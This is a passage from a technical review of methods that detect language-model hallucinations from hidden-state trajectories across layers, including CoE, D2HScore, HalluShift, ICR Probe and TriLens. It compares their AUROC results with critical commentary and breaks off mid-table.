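This result makes it hard to define an unstable trajectory, because the correct answers took longer, more roundabout paths, while the wrong answers had larger changes of direction. If a detector treated both properties as signs of error, the two signals would partly cancel out.

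The two differences may have a common cause. Wang and colleagues observed that the intermediate states of wrong answers were closer to the origin, where a step of a given length changes the vector's direction by a larger angle. Correct answers may simply have longer vectors in the middle layers, which would both lengthen the path and shrink the angles. Comparing CoE with vector length alone would test this explanation.

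The distributions for individual right and wrong answers must overlap, although Wang and colleagues describe them as not overlapping. Complete separation would give an AUROC of 100 on their 0 to 100 scale, and CoE-R reached only 63.1 for the same model on MMLU. Choosing the signs required labelled answers, although computing the finished score doesn't. Since the four datasets reappear in the main tests, the results for the other models are better evidence than those for Qwen2-7B.

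### Results on seven models

The main experiment used seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters. It added two easier datasets, GSM8K for grade-school mathematics and CommonsenseQA for everyday reasoning. The models reasoned step by step and wrote their own answers, so this was a test on live generation. Wang and colleagues compared CoE with ten other label-free methods, including the entropy of the final prediction and a method that rewords the prompt and checks whether the answers agree. The table shows the average AUROC over the seven models:

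| Domain | Best of ten baselines | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.1 | 69.4 | 75.2 |
| Reasoning | 55.2 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| Knowledge | 56.1 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Understanding | 59.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 |

CoE beat the best baseline in every domain, but outside mathematics it was a weak detector, with average AUROCs below 67. Individual results could be much worse than the averages. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of only 38.4, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. Step length alone reached 74.9 on the same task, so subtracting the angles must have caused the reversal. CoE-C reached 77.2 on that task.

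Wang and colleagues also tested step length and angle separately on four models. In three, CoE-C stayed within 2.4 points of step length alone in all four domains. This is expected, because adding the same amount to every angle does not change CoE-C. The angles mattered more in Llama 2 7B, where CoE-C reached 55.5 in reading comprehension, compared with 46.6 for step length alone.

A fixed formula may transfer better to new tasks than a trained classifier. Using Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues compared CoE with ITI, which other researchers had trained on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, ITI scored 83.5 and CoE-C scored 74.7. On GSM8K, MATH and TheoremQA, ITI scored below 50, while the two versions of CoE scored between 60.5 and 75.2. Wang and colleagues didn't include a probe trained on mathematical answers, which would be a fairer comparison for those three datasets.

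### Later tests by other researchers

In newer models, CoE has usually performed worse than in the original experiment. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) measured its two components, step length and angle, in three models that write long chains of reasoning. They averaged the hidden states over blocks of 500 tokens and tested the models on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and route planning. Step length had an average AUROC of 58 and angle 67, with spreads of 17 and 14 points. The entropy of the final answer did worse, at 44. They did not test the scores that combine the two components.

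In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CoE on four models and six reasoning tasks. Its AUROC ranged from 38 for Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science questions to 75 for Qwen3-4B on MATH. CoE averaged 61 over the 24 combinations of model and task, compared with 55 for the highest final probability, so it kept some of its advantage over final confidence. A linear probe trained on labelled answers averaged 71 and did better than CoE in 21 of the 24 combinations.

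*Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies CoE's length and angle to successive tokens instead of successive layers, and takes the vectors from the cache that a model keeps to speed up writing. It is not an independent test of the original CoE, because Xing, Li and colleagues copied their figures for that method from Wang and colleagues. The figures they list under MATH and TheoremQA are Wang and colleagues' averages for the whole mathematics and reasoning domains, each of which covers two datasets.

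In the paper's own results for Qwen2-7B on TheoremQA, the new score had an AUROC of 88.9, while the highest token probability had an AUROC of 4.9. Reversing the sign of that baseline would raise its AUROC to 95.1, above the new score. Such a strong link between confidence and error is unusual, and may mean that many wrong answers had an obvious peculiarity, such as repeated text.

### The analogy with fast and slow thinking

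Wang and colleagues explain their method by analogy with a theory of human thought in which slow, deliberate thinking takes a longer path than fast, intuitive thinking and is more often correct. They expected the hidden states of correct answers to look more like slow thinking.

The analogy fits the path lengths, but a longer path through the layers isn't slower or more deliberate. The model applies the same layers to every token and does the same amount of arithmetic however far the hidden state moves. A path can also lengthen just because a vector grows, as in the example with (2, 2) and (4, 4). The angles fit the analogy less well. If wrong answers came from a direct path, their paths should change direction less, but they changed direction more.

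Vilas and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the path from token to token, where the analogy should apply better because a language model can do extra work by writing more text before it answers. Reasoning that moved farther in total was less often correct. Correctness had a rank correlation of −0.38 with total movement, 0.28 with net change from beginning to end, and 0.32 with steady movement towards the final state. *Beyond Scalars* reports a similar result, in which wrong reasoning turned more sharply and covered less net distance.

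These two studies trace paths across tokens, while CoE traces them across layers, so both findings can be true. But the two studies undermine the idea that a wandering path reflects careful thought. The evidence for CoE is its measured accuracy, not the analogy to careful thought.

### D2HScore

CoE gives every token of an answer equal weight, so a comma counts as much as the number that answers the question. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, object to this and follow only the tokens that seem important. At each layer, they select the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token of the answer, and average their hidden states to get a vector k_l. Their drift score is the average distance between neighbouring layers:

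drift = (1/(L−1)) · Σ ‖k_(l+1) − k_l‖

A second score, dispersion, measures how far the hidden states of an answer's tokens lie from their average within each layer:

dispersion = (1/L) · Σ(l) [ (1/T) · Σ(t) ‖z_l(t) − h_l‖ ]

D2HScore normalises dispersion and drift and averages them, and a low score indicates a hallucination. Like CoE, it treats large movement across layers as evidence against hallucination. Unlike CoE-R, drift is not divided by the direct distance between the first and last layers, so doubling every hidden state would double drift but leave CoE-R unchanged.

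With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, drift alone had an AUROC of 76 and dispersion alone 74. Dispersion compares tokens within the same layer, so about half of the combined score does not measure how hidden states change across layers. The success of D2HScore is therefore only partly evidence that tracking those changes helps detect hallucinations.

Ding and colleagues tested D2HScore on models' own answers to English questions from four of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used. It had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 72.5. CoE-C averaged 65.2, the entropy of the final prediction 61.0 and CoE-R 58.9. The hidden states added little to some of the highest results. For a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, D2HScore reached 93.1 on MMLU, compared with 88.8 for entropy.

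The experiment also reproduced the reversal in Qwen1.5-7B, where CoE-R scored 43.1 on GSM8K and 48.7 on MMLU. Its AUROC of 54.69 on Belebele is identical to the one Wang and colleagues report, so it may not be a separate measurement.

### HalluShift

CoE and D2HScore fix in advance which changes count as good signs, but a trained detector can learn this from examples. *HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compares layers that are two apart and computes two measures for each pair. The first is the cosine similarity of the two layers' vectors. For the second, it applies a softmax to each vector's entries, which turns the vector into a distribution without decoding it into words, and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times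 the distance it moves.

HalluShift applies these measures to the hidden states and the attention outputs, and averages them over the tokens of the answer. It adds several features of the output probabilities, such as the lowest top-token probability in the answer and the average change in that probability from token to token. A small neural network combines all these features into a score between 0 and 1.

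Dasgupta and colleagues had the models write answers of up to 64 tokens. They labelled them with BLEURT, a program that estimates how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer. They trained the network on 75% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The AUROCs for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

| Dataset | Perplexity | HaloScope | HalluShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 78.6 | 89.9 |
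| TriviaQA | 72.1 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| CoQA | 69.5 | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| TyDiQA | 78.5 | 94.0 | 87.6 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model. HaloScope, the strongest competing method, is trained on unlabelled answers, so HalluShift had the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues cite SAPLMA, the single-layer probe, but leave it out of this comparison.

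They also removed groups of features on TruthfulQA. The Wasserstein distances alone reached 81.5, the cosine similarities alone 80.9 and the two together 84.6. Adding the output probabilities raised this to 89.9. The changes between layers clearly carry a signal, but there is no test of the output probabilities alone, so the experiment can't show how much the layers add to them. Only about 200 TruthfulQA questions were left for testing, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

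The detector transferred well in at least one case, scoring 88.4 on TyDiQA after training on TruthfulQA, slightly more than after training on TyDiQA itself. But its judgments can depend heavily on the threshold. In an example about whether rats are good at cooking, HalluShift gave the false answer 0.99 and the true answer 0.47, just below the 0.5 threshold for a hallucination. In a later controlled test, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that a method it calls HalluShift performed near chance, but it used a single cosine distance between two layers instead of this trained network.

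### Eleven geometric features

HalluShift's neural network doesn't show which changes it uses as signs of error. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) use a linear classifier, whose weights can be inspected. They study four-option multiple-choice questions and look only at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses a letter.

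Their path leaves out attention. If m_l is the vector that the feed-forward part of layer l adds to the residual stream, the position after layer l is the sum of these vectors so far:

s_l = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_l

They describe this path with eleven features at every layer:

| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
| Where the large updates occur | Relative size of the update; share of the path already covered |
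| Whether updates agree with earlier ones | Cosine with the previous update; curvature; cosine with the position so far |
| How updates relate to the endpoint | Direction of the position; direction of the update; signed support; opposition; sideways share |
| How direct the path is | Net distance divided by path length |

Several of these features carry the same information. Curvature is one minus the cosine with the previous update, and signed support equals the direction of the update. The classifier also receives a second copy of every feature, multiplied by the model's final confidence, so ten distinct features per layer give 640 inputs for a model with 32 layers.

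Eusebi and colleagues evaluate the classifier by its AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. To compute this, they rank the answers from most to least confident, calculate the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and average these rates. Suppose four answers, in ranked order, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong answer had come last, the AURC would be 0.063. Lower is better, and the published figures are AURC values multiplied by 100.

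The classifier had a lower AURC than final confidence in 41 of 45 combinations of nine models and five datasets. The difference was largest where final confidence predicted correctness poorly. For Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, the AURC was 50.5 with final confidence and 28.7 with the classifier. A version of the classifier without final confidence among its inputs still had a lower AURC than final confidence in 35 combinations.

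Eusebi and colleagues also compared answers within groups of similar final confidence. Confidence had an AUROC of only about 50 to 60 within these groups, except among the most confident answers, and the classifier did better in nearly every group. This is more convincing evidence that the path adds information than an overall comparison, where a trajectory score may partly repeat the final probability.

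The path contained less usable information than the hidden states themselves. For comparison, Eusebi and colleagues trained a neural network on the full hidden states of all layers, and it had a lower AURC than the geometric features in 35 of the 45 combinations. The gap was widest on HaluSum, a set of questions about summaries, where the AURC for DeepSeek-7B was 29.3 with the geometric features and 14.8 with the full hidden states. They count the geometric features as matching or beating the network in 24 combinations, but this fits their figures only if a result up to one point worse counts as a match.

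The weights suggest that errors take different forms in different tasks. In Qwen2.5-14B, errors on HaluSum tended to involve unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network, which is consistent with the idea that a late change is a warning sign. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, the strongest sign of an error was a sideways movement in the middle layers, and no late change stood out.

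CoE treats an indirect path as evidence of a correct answer, but on HaluSum a direct path predicted correctness. Two MMLU answers, one right and one wrong, both had a confidence of about 0.97, and the wrong one had an unusually straight path in the second half of the network, as CoE would predict. One pair can't establish a pattern, and individual weights are hard to interpret when the features overlap so much. The two methods also measure different paths, since CoE includes the contribution of attention.

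Eusebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and task. When they left one dataset out of the training data and tested on it, the classifier beat final confidence in only some combinations.

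## ICR Probe and classifiers trained on all layers

Eusebi and colleagues' classifier uses only what the feed-forward parts add to the hidden state. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer and estimates which contributed more to the update. ICR stands for Information Contribution to Residual Stream. Attention draws on tokens already in the text, while the feed-forward part adds knowledge from the model's weights, so the balance might differ between a remembered answer and an invented one.

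### The ICR score

Let Δx_i be the update of token i at a given layer, which is the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs. An obvious measure would be attention's share of this sum. Zhang and colleagues reject it because the feed-forward part takes the attention output as an input, so it may just reinforce what attention has brought in. They instead check whether the update points towards the tokens that received the most attention:

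1. Average the attention scores of token i over all attention heads, and apply a softmax to get a distribution over the tokens in the context.
2. Project the update onto the hidden state x_j of each of those tokens. The result is large if the update points in the direction of x_j.
3. Apply a softmax to these projections to get a second distribution.
4. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention, and calculate the JSD between the two distributions.

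In symbols,

p_ij = (Δx_i · x_j) / ‖x_i‖

ICR_i = JSD( softmax(p_i), attention_i )

The published formula divides by the length of x_i, although the explanation next to it describes the length of x_j, which is what a projection requires. The difference disappears if all the hidden states have a length of one. Suppose the context has three tokens with hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | ICR score |
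|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Update (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Update (−2, 1) | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The update (2, 1) has projections of 2, 1 and −2, which the softmax turns into nearly the same distribution as attention. The update (−2, 1) points towards a token that received almost no attention. Zhang and colleagues take a low score to mean that attention drove the update and a high score to mean that the feed-forward part did.

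This interpretation is indirect because attention multiplies the hidden states of other tokens by learned matrices, so its output can point in a different direction from those hidden states. An update made entirely by attention could therefore have a high score.

The pattern across layers also raises doubts. In Qwen2.5, the score was low in layers 0 to 3, highest around layers 10 to 15, and lower again after layer 21. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that attention dominates the early and late layers and the feed-forward parts dominate the middle. But Stolfo and colleagues' study of arithmetic, which they cite as motivation, found the reverse.

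Zhang and colleagues also tested on Gemma-2 a version that replaced the attention scores with equal values for all tokens, so that its score measures only how unevenly the update points towards the tokens in the context. On HaluEval, a dataset for hallucination detection, the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.799. Across four datasets, this version kept 83% to 91% of the full version's advantage over chance. Most of the signal therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with attention.

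### Results of the probe

To classify an answer, ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over the answer's tokens. A small neural network uses these averages, one per layer, to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. For Gemma-2, which has 42 layers, the network has 15,873 weights and biases.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, trained on 80% and tested on the rest. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. The table compares the AUROC of ICR Probe with that of SAPLMA, the single-layer probe:

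| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Gemma-2 9B | ICR Probe | **0.844** | **0.814** | **0.841** | **0.800** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SAPLMA | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.775 | **0.823** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ICR Probe | **0.800** | **0.746** | **0.792** | 0.768 |
| Llama-3 8B | SAPLMA | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.770 | **0.765** |
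| Llama-3 8B | ICR Probe | **0.760** | **0.763** | **0.798** | 0.733 |

ICR Probe did better in ten of the twelve combinations. The other two were on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA's AUROC was higher by 0.055 for Qwen2.5 and 0.032 for Llama-3. The dataset itself may not explain these exceptions, because ICR Probe did better on TriviaQA with the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. In all twelve combinations, ICR Probe also had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, which samples several answers and compares their meanings.

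The comparison with SAPLMA is weakened because Zhang and colleagues don't report which layer they used for it, and the choice of layer made a large difference in Azaria and Mitchell's own tests. Zhang and colleagues did tune their own detector, whose AUROC on TriviaQA with Gemma-2 rose from 0.641 with the shallowest network they tried to 0.800 with the one they chose. These results therefore don't show whether ICR Probe beats a well-tuned probe.

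There is better evidence that ICR scores from different layers complement one another. For Qwen2.5 on HaluEval, the raw score from the best single layer, layer 11, had an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.800 for the probe on all layers. For Gemma-2, the best layer reached 0.731, while the probe reached at least 0.800 on every dataset. Some of this gain may come from training, since the single-layer scores were used without a trained classifier.

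Removing layers from Gemma-2's probe gives a cleaner test, because every version had a trained classifier:

| Layers in the probe | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Without early layers (0–13) | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Without middle layers (15–28) | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Without late layers (29–41) | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

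Every group of layers contributed on every dataset. The middle layers mattered most on three of the datasets, and the late layers mattered most on HaluEval.

The probe works less well on individual tokens. A model asked for the area of a business district answered "18.5 hectares", when the correct answer was 100 hectares. The probe gave the digit "8" a 0.99 probability of being correct but gave "hectares", the correct unit, only 0.04. It also gave high probabilities to full stops and the word "The" in wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that common tokens act as noise, and the average over an answer includes them.

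### Transfer between datasets

A user rarely has labelled answers to exactly the questions that a model will face. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. With Gemma-2, the AUROC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA. The results for Llama-3 varied more:

| Trained on | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
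| HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.629 |
| SQuAD | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.729 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.675 | 0.733 |

The probe trained on HotpotQA did better on HaluEval than the probe trained on HaluEval, which may be explained by the fact that HaluEval's question-answering examples come from HotpotQA. Transfer to TriviaQA was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues state that all the values are above 0.6, but the probes trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA reached only 0.566 and 0.593 on TriviaQA.

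### Comparing every pair of layers

ICR Probe measures each layer's update separately. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare every layer with every other layer. They take the hidden state of a relevant token, such as the last token of the answer, and apply a softmax to its entries at each layer, as HalluShift does. They then calculate the KL divergence for each pair of layers:

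S(i, j) = KL( p_i ‖ p_j )

A model with 32 layers gives a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 values. The diagonal is always zero. KL divergence depends on the order of the two layers, so both halves of the table carry information. Boosted decision trees learn to predict from this table whether the answer is correct, with each new tree correcting the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

Badash and colleagues chose a linear probe as their main baseline, with the same kind of supervision. They tested both methods on three models and on tasks that ranged from trivia to sentiment classification. Their main metric is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a detector's warnings are as it catches a larger share of the cases. The table shows how many percentage points the layer comparisons gained or lost relative to the probe:

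| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.80 | +2.86 |
| Qwen3 14B | −1.37 | +0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.72 | +1.35 |

The probe was slightly better when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and slightly worse when they came from different ones. This may be because the probe picks up details that help on one dataset but help little on others. The table of divergences discards many of those details, along with some useful information.

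Badash and colleagues also report that their method gives more accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score. They define this as one minus the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so higher is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.75. Some values are hard to reconcile with this definition. The probe scored 0.044 on mathematics problems with a compressed version of Qwen3 14B, which would require its predictions to be confidently wrong almost every time.

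The value looks more like an ordinary Brier loss, for which lower is better. If so, the probe's probabilities were more accurate than those of the layer comparisons, which scored 0.245 on the same problems. The AUPRC results don't have this ambiguity and are better evidence.

In Mistral 7B, the trees relied mainly on comparisons between nearby layers, but in Qwen3 14B, comparisons between distant layers also had a large influence. A rule that compares only neighbouring layers, as CoE does, could miss some of the signal in a model like Qwen3 14B.

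### Following tokens through one layer

*HD-NDEs* (2025) takes the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at one layer, by default the last, and follows how they change from token to token. Its results are therefore evidence about reading more tokens, not more layers.

The motivation is a weakness of SAPLMA, which reads only the last token. If a false word occurs early in a sentence and the ending is the same as in the true version, the last hidden states may look almost identical. The researchers behind HD-NDEs treat the sequence of hidden states as points on a continuous path and model it with a neural differential equation, in which a neural network gives the rate of change. They tried three versions:

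- An ordinary differential equation, dz = f(t, z) dt, calculates the whole path from its starting point.
- A controlled differential equation, dz = f(t, z) dY, adjusts the path as each new token's hidden state, Y, comes in.
- A stochastic differential equation, dz = f(t, z) dt + g(t, z) dW, adds random noise, W.

The state z is a compressed summary of the answer so far. In the simplest method of solving the ordinary differential equation, each step adds the rate of change to the current state. If z is 1.0 and the network gives a rate of 0.2, the next value is 1.2. A linear classifier then uses the path of z to estimate whether the answer is false.

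The researchers tested the method on supplied statements that differed by only a few words, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They also compared it with SAPLMA at the same layers. These are the AUROCs for Vicuna 13B on statements about companies:

| Layer | SAPLMA | Controlled equation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.4 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| 24 | 71.0 | 80.2 |
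| 28 | 68.1 | 78.9 |
| Last | 68.2 | 79.8 |

Choosing a better layer raised SAPLMA's AUROC by less than three points, while following all the tokens raised it by about ten. The token comparison uses the same data and layer, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the equations from the benefit of reading more tokens. Training an ordinary classifier on hidden states averaged over the tokens would help separate the two.

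On four question-answering datasets, the advantage over single-token probes was under six points, and SAPLMA sometimes beat two of the three versions. For these tests, the researchers selected the right and wrong answers whose wording differed most. They acknowledge that this made the answers easier to tell apart from the last token alone. The gap may therefore be small more because the test was easy than because the detectors are equally good.

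### Combining trajectories with other features

Some classifiers combine changes between layers with the hidden states themselves. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between each pair of neighbouring layers, as CoCoA does. It combines these distances with the final hidden state, a weighted mixture of all the layers' hidden states, and the change in that mixture since the previous token. A small neural network uses these inputs to give each token a risk, and the detector averages the risks over the answer.

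The published formula leaves out a step, because it adds a mixture with 64 entries to a final hidden state with 4,096. Badu tested several versions on Llama 3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | 75.5 |
| Distances between layers only | 70.1 |
| Best single layer (24) | 66.8 |
| Final layer, with a network of matched size | 66.4 |
| Entropy of the output | 55.8 |

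These are the right baselines for a trajectory classifier because they cover both the choice of layer and the size of the network. The distances alone also beat the best single layer, with only 31 numbers per token.

However, Badu kept only 15% of the 817 questions for testing, or about 123. If half the answers were right, an AUROC of 75.5 would have a margin of error of roughly nine points. The lead over the best single layer was 8.7 points. Both detectors were tested on the same questions, so this difference is more certain than either score, but the true lead could still be much smaller.

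When Badu shuffled the order of the layers, the AUROC fell to 58.3. This might mean that the order carries information, but if the classifier had been trained on layers in the normal order, shuffling them would make it perform worse either way.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) summarises each layer with ordinary statistics, including the length of the hidden state, the mean and spread of its entries, the share close to zero, and kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate the entries. It calculates these statistics for up to 32 layers and adds features of the output probabilities. A neural network then extracts features from the sequence of layers, and six further classifiers use them to vote on whether the output is a hallucination, with learned weights for each vote.

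The detector had AUROCs above 98 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on both HaluEval and TriviaQA, compared with the 80.0 to 89.4 listed for SAPLMA. But the SAPLMA figures, like nearly all the other baseline figures, are identical to those in *HD-NDEs*, an earlier study that used different TriviaQA data. *HD-NDEs* selected pairs of answers that differed as much as possible in wording, while Alvi and colleagues paired reference answers with errors written by a small model, Gemma-2 2B. The table therefore doesn't show how SAPLMA would perform on Alvi and colleagues' data.

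On TriviaQA, every correct answer comes from the dataset and every wrong answer comes from Gemma, so a classifier could do well by recognising Gemma's style without learning anything about truth. Some features of that style could survive translation, so the AUROC of 95.5 on a French version with Mistral 7B doesn't rule this out.

Alvi and colleagues ran one test relevant to the number of layers, in which they replaced the trajectory with the final layer. The AUROC fell by about five points, for example from 98.4 to 93.3 for Mistral 7B on HaluEval. Both versions used the same data, but the final layer is usually not the best one for a probe.

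The studies differ widely in what they compare with a single layer:

| Study | What the classifier reads | Single-layer baseline on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One ICR score per layer | SAPLMA, with no reported choice of layer |
| Badash and colleagues | Divergences between all pairs of layers | Linear probe with the same kind of supervision |
| *HD-NDEs* | All tokens at one layer | SAPLMA at five matching layers, for one model and topic |
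| Badu | Distances between layers and hidden states | Best layer, and a network of matched size on the final layer |
| Alvi and colleagues | Statistics of each layer and output features | Final layer only |

None of these comparisons shows that a trajectory across layers reliably beats a probe whose layer, classifier and training settings were chosen just as carefully. Badu's comparison comes closest to that standard, but its test set is small. Badash and colleagues' comparison covers more data, and the probe did slightly better on familiar questions.

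### Gains and risks of more layers

Reading several layers removes the need to choose one, and Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much this helps, using supplied answers from three datasets. On TruthfulQA, the best layer was layer 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Their method, LayerMix, trains a separate linear probe on each layer and uses cross-validation on the training data to find the five best. It then averages the predictions of those five probes:

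| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of the five best layers (LayerMix) | 0.954 |

LayerMix matched the best layer without requiring that layer to be identified in advance, and the extra work took about 35 seconds. The benefit is modest, because using the middle layer of every model scored only 0.013 lower. LayerMix combines separate probes and doesn't use the changes between layers, so a detector can gain from several layers without tracking those changes.

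Several layers can also help by cancelling noise. Suppose K probes have equally noisy scores, with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

σ² · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/K ]

Averaging five probes reduces the variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring layers share most of their content because each layer only adds to the hidden state. Their probes therefore probably make similar errors, which would explain why LayerMix gained only 0.002 over the best single layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a larger gain of 0.017 from combining four layers that were farther apart.

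Adding layers also adds features, which makes it easier for a classifier to learn coincidences in the training data. The hidden states of one token at 32 layers contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. A linear classifier trained on that many features and only 817 questions could almost certainly fit any assignment of "right" and "wrong" labels, even a random one. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits this problem. When Lee and colleagues joined the hidden states of three layers into one long vector, the AUROC was 0.870, well below that of the best single layer.

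Compressing each layer to a few numbers avoids having too many features, but it can discard the signal. On the same data, 12 features describing how the length of the hidden state changes across layers reached 0.773, and the differences between neighbouring layers reached 0.810. Lee and colleagues built these simple designs for the comparison. Their paper also reports low scores for ICR Probe, but the version it describes replaces the ICR score with length ratios and cosine similarities, so those scores do not test the original method.

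A classifier can also learn cues that belong to one dataset. Lee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of true answers from that of false answers, which gives a direction that separates the two groups. Within TruthfulQA, the directions from two separate sets of question categories were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.85. Between datasets, the average was only 0.12, so the directions were almost unrelated. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. The directions could also differ because the datasets' creators wrote the false answers in different ways.

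Transfer from supplied answers to a model's own answers was even worse. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the best single-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. When Lee and colleagues used the direction from those answers to score 817 answers that the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

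## TriLens and uncertainty at every layer

A detector may transfer better than Lee and colleagues' direction did if it reduces each layer to a few numbers with a fixed meaning, such as the entropy of the decoded prediction. This would give it less room to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of the logit-lens prediction at every layer. They chose entropy because tokens have no natural order, and entropy, unlike an average over the vocabulary, doesn't depend on how tokens are numbered. To test what a change in entropy means, they also counted how many of the most probable tokens it took to reach 60% of the total probability. When entropy rose from one layer to the next, this count usually rose too, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.88 in four models, so rising entropy usually means that the probability is spread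 over more tokens.

### Three entropies per layer

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, turned this idea into a hallucination detector. They apply the logit lens at three places in every layer: the attention output a(l), the feed-forward output m(l), and the residual stream x(l) after the layer has added both. They keep only the entropy of each distribution:

H_a(l) = H( lens(a(l)) )

H_m(l) = H( lens(m(l)) )

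H_x(l) = H( lens(x(l)) )

This gives 84 numbers for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small neural network learns from labelled answers to turn these numbers into a risk score.

Yang and colleagues expect the three distributions to sharpen together when an answer is right, because attention brings in the relevant context and the feed-forward part retrieves a matching fact. When an answer is wrong, the two parts may favour different tokens, in which case the entropies should stay higher or rise again at a later layer.

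Suppose the attention output gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney and Melbourne 0.05 each, while the feed-forward output gives Sydney 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. Both entropies are 0.39 nats, just as they would be if both outputs favoured the same city. If the residual stream ends up with 0.475 each for Canberra and Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne, its entropy is 0.86 nats, which is the only one of the three values that reflects the conflict.

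Low entropy for one part also doesn't show that the part had a large effect. The final normalisation rescales every vector, so a feed-forward output that hardly changes the residual stream can produce as sharp a distribution as one that changes it greatly. Yang and colleagues accept that these distributions aren't predictions of the next token and use them only as diagnostic signals.

The detector needs only one forward pass through the model, but for Llama-3-8B its 96 readings take roughly six times as much arithmetic per scored token as the pass itself. Each reading multiplies a vector by a matrix with about 525 million entries.

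### Results on four datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the three models on four question-answering datasets. They sampled 10,000 items from each, half of them right and half wrong, trained on 80% and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their main competitor was ICR Probe, which estimates whether attention or the feed-forward part drove each layer's update. These are the AUROCs:

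| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | SAPLMA | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.777 |
| Gemma-2 9B | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2 9B | TriLens | **0.928** | **0.927** | **0.943** | **0.911** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SAPLMA | 0.773 | 0.702 | 0.769 | **0.830** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ICR Probe | 0.808 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriLens | **0.905** | **0.906** | **0.924** | 0.810 |
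| Llama-3 8B | SAPLMA | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.759 |
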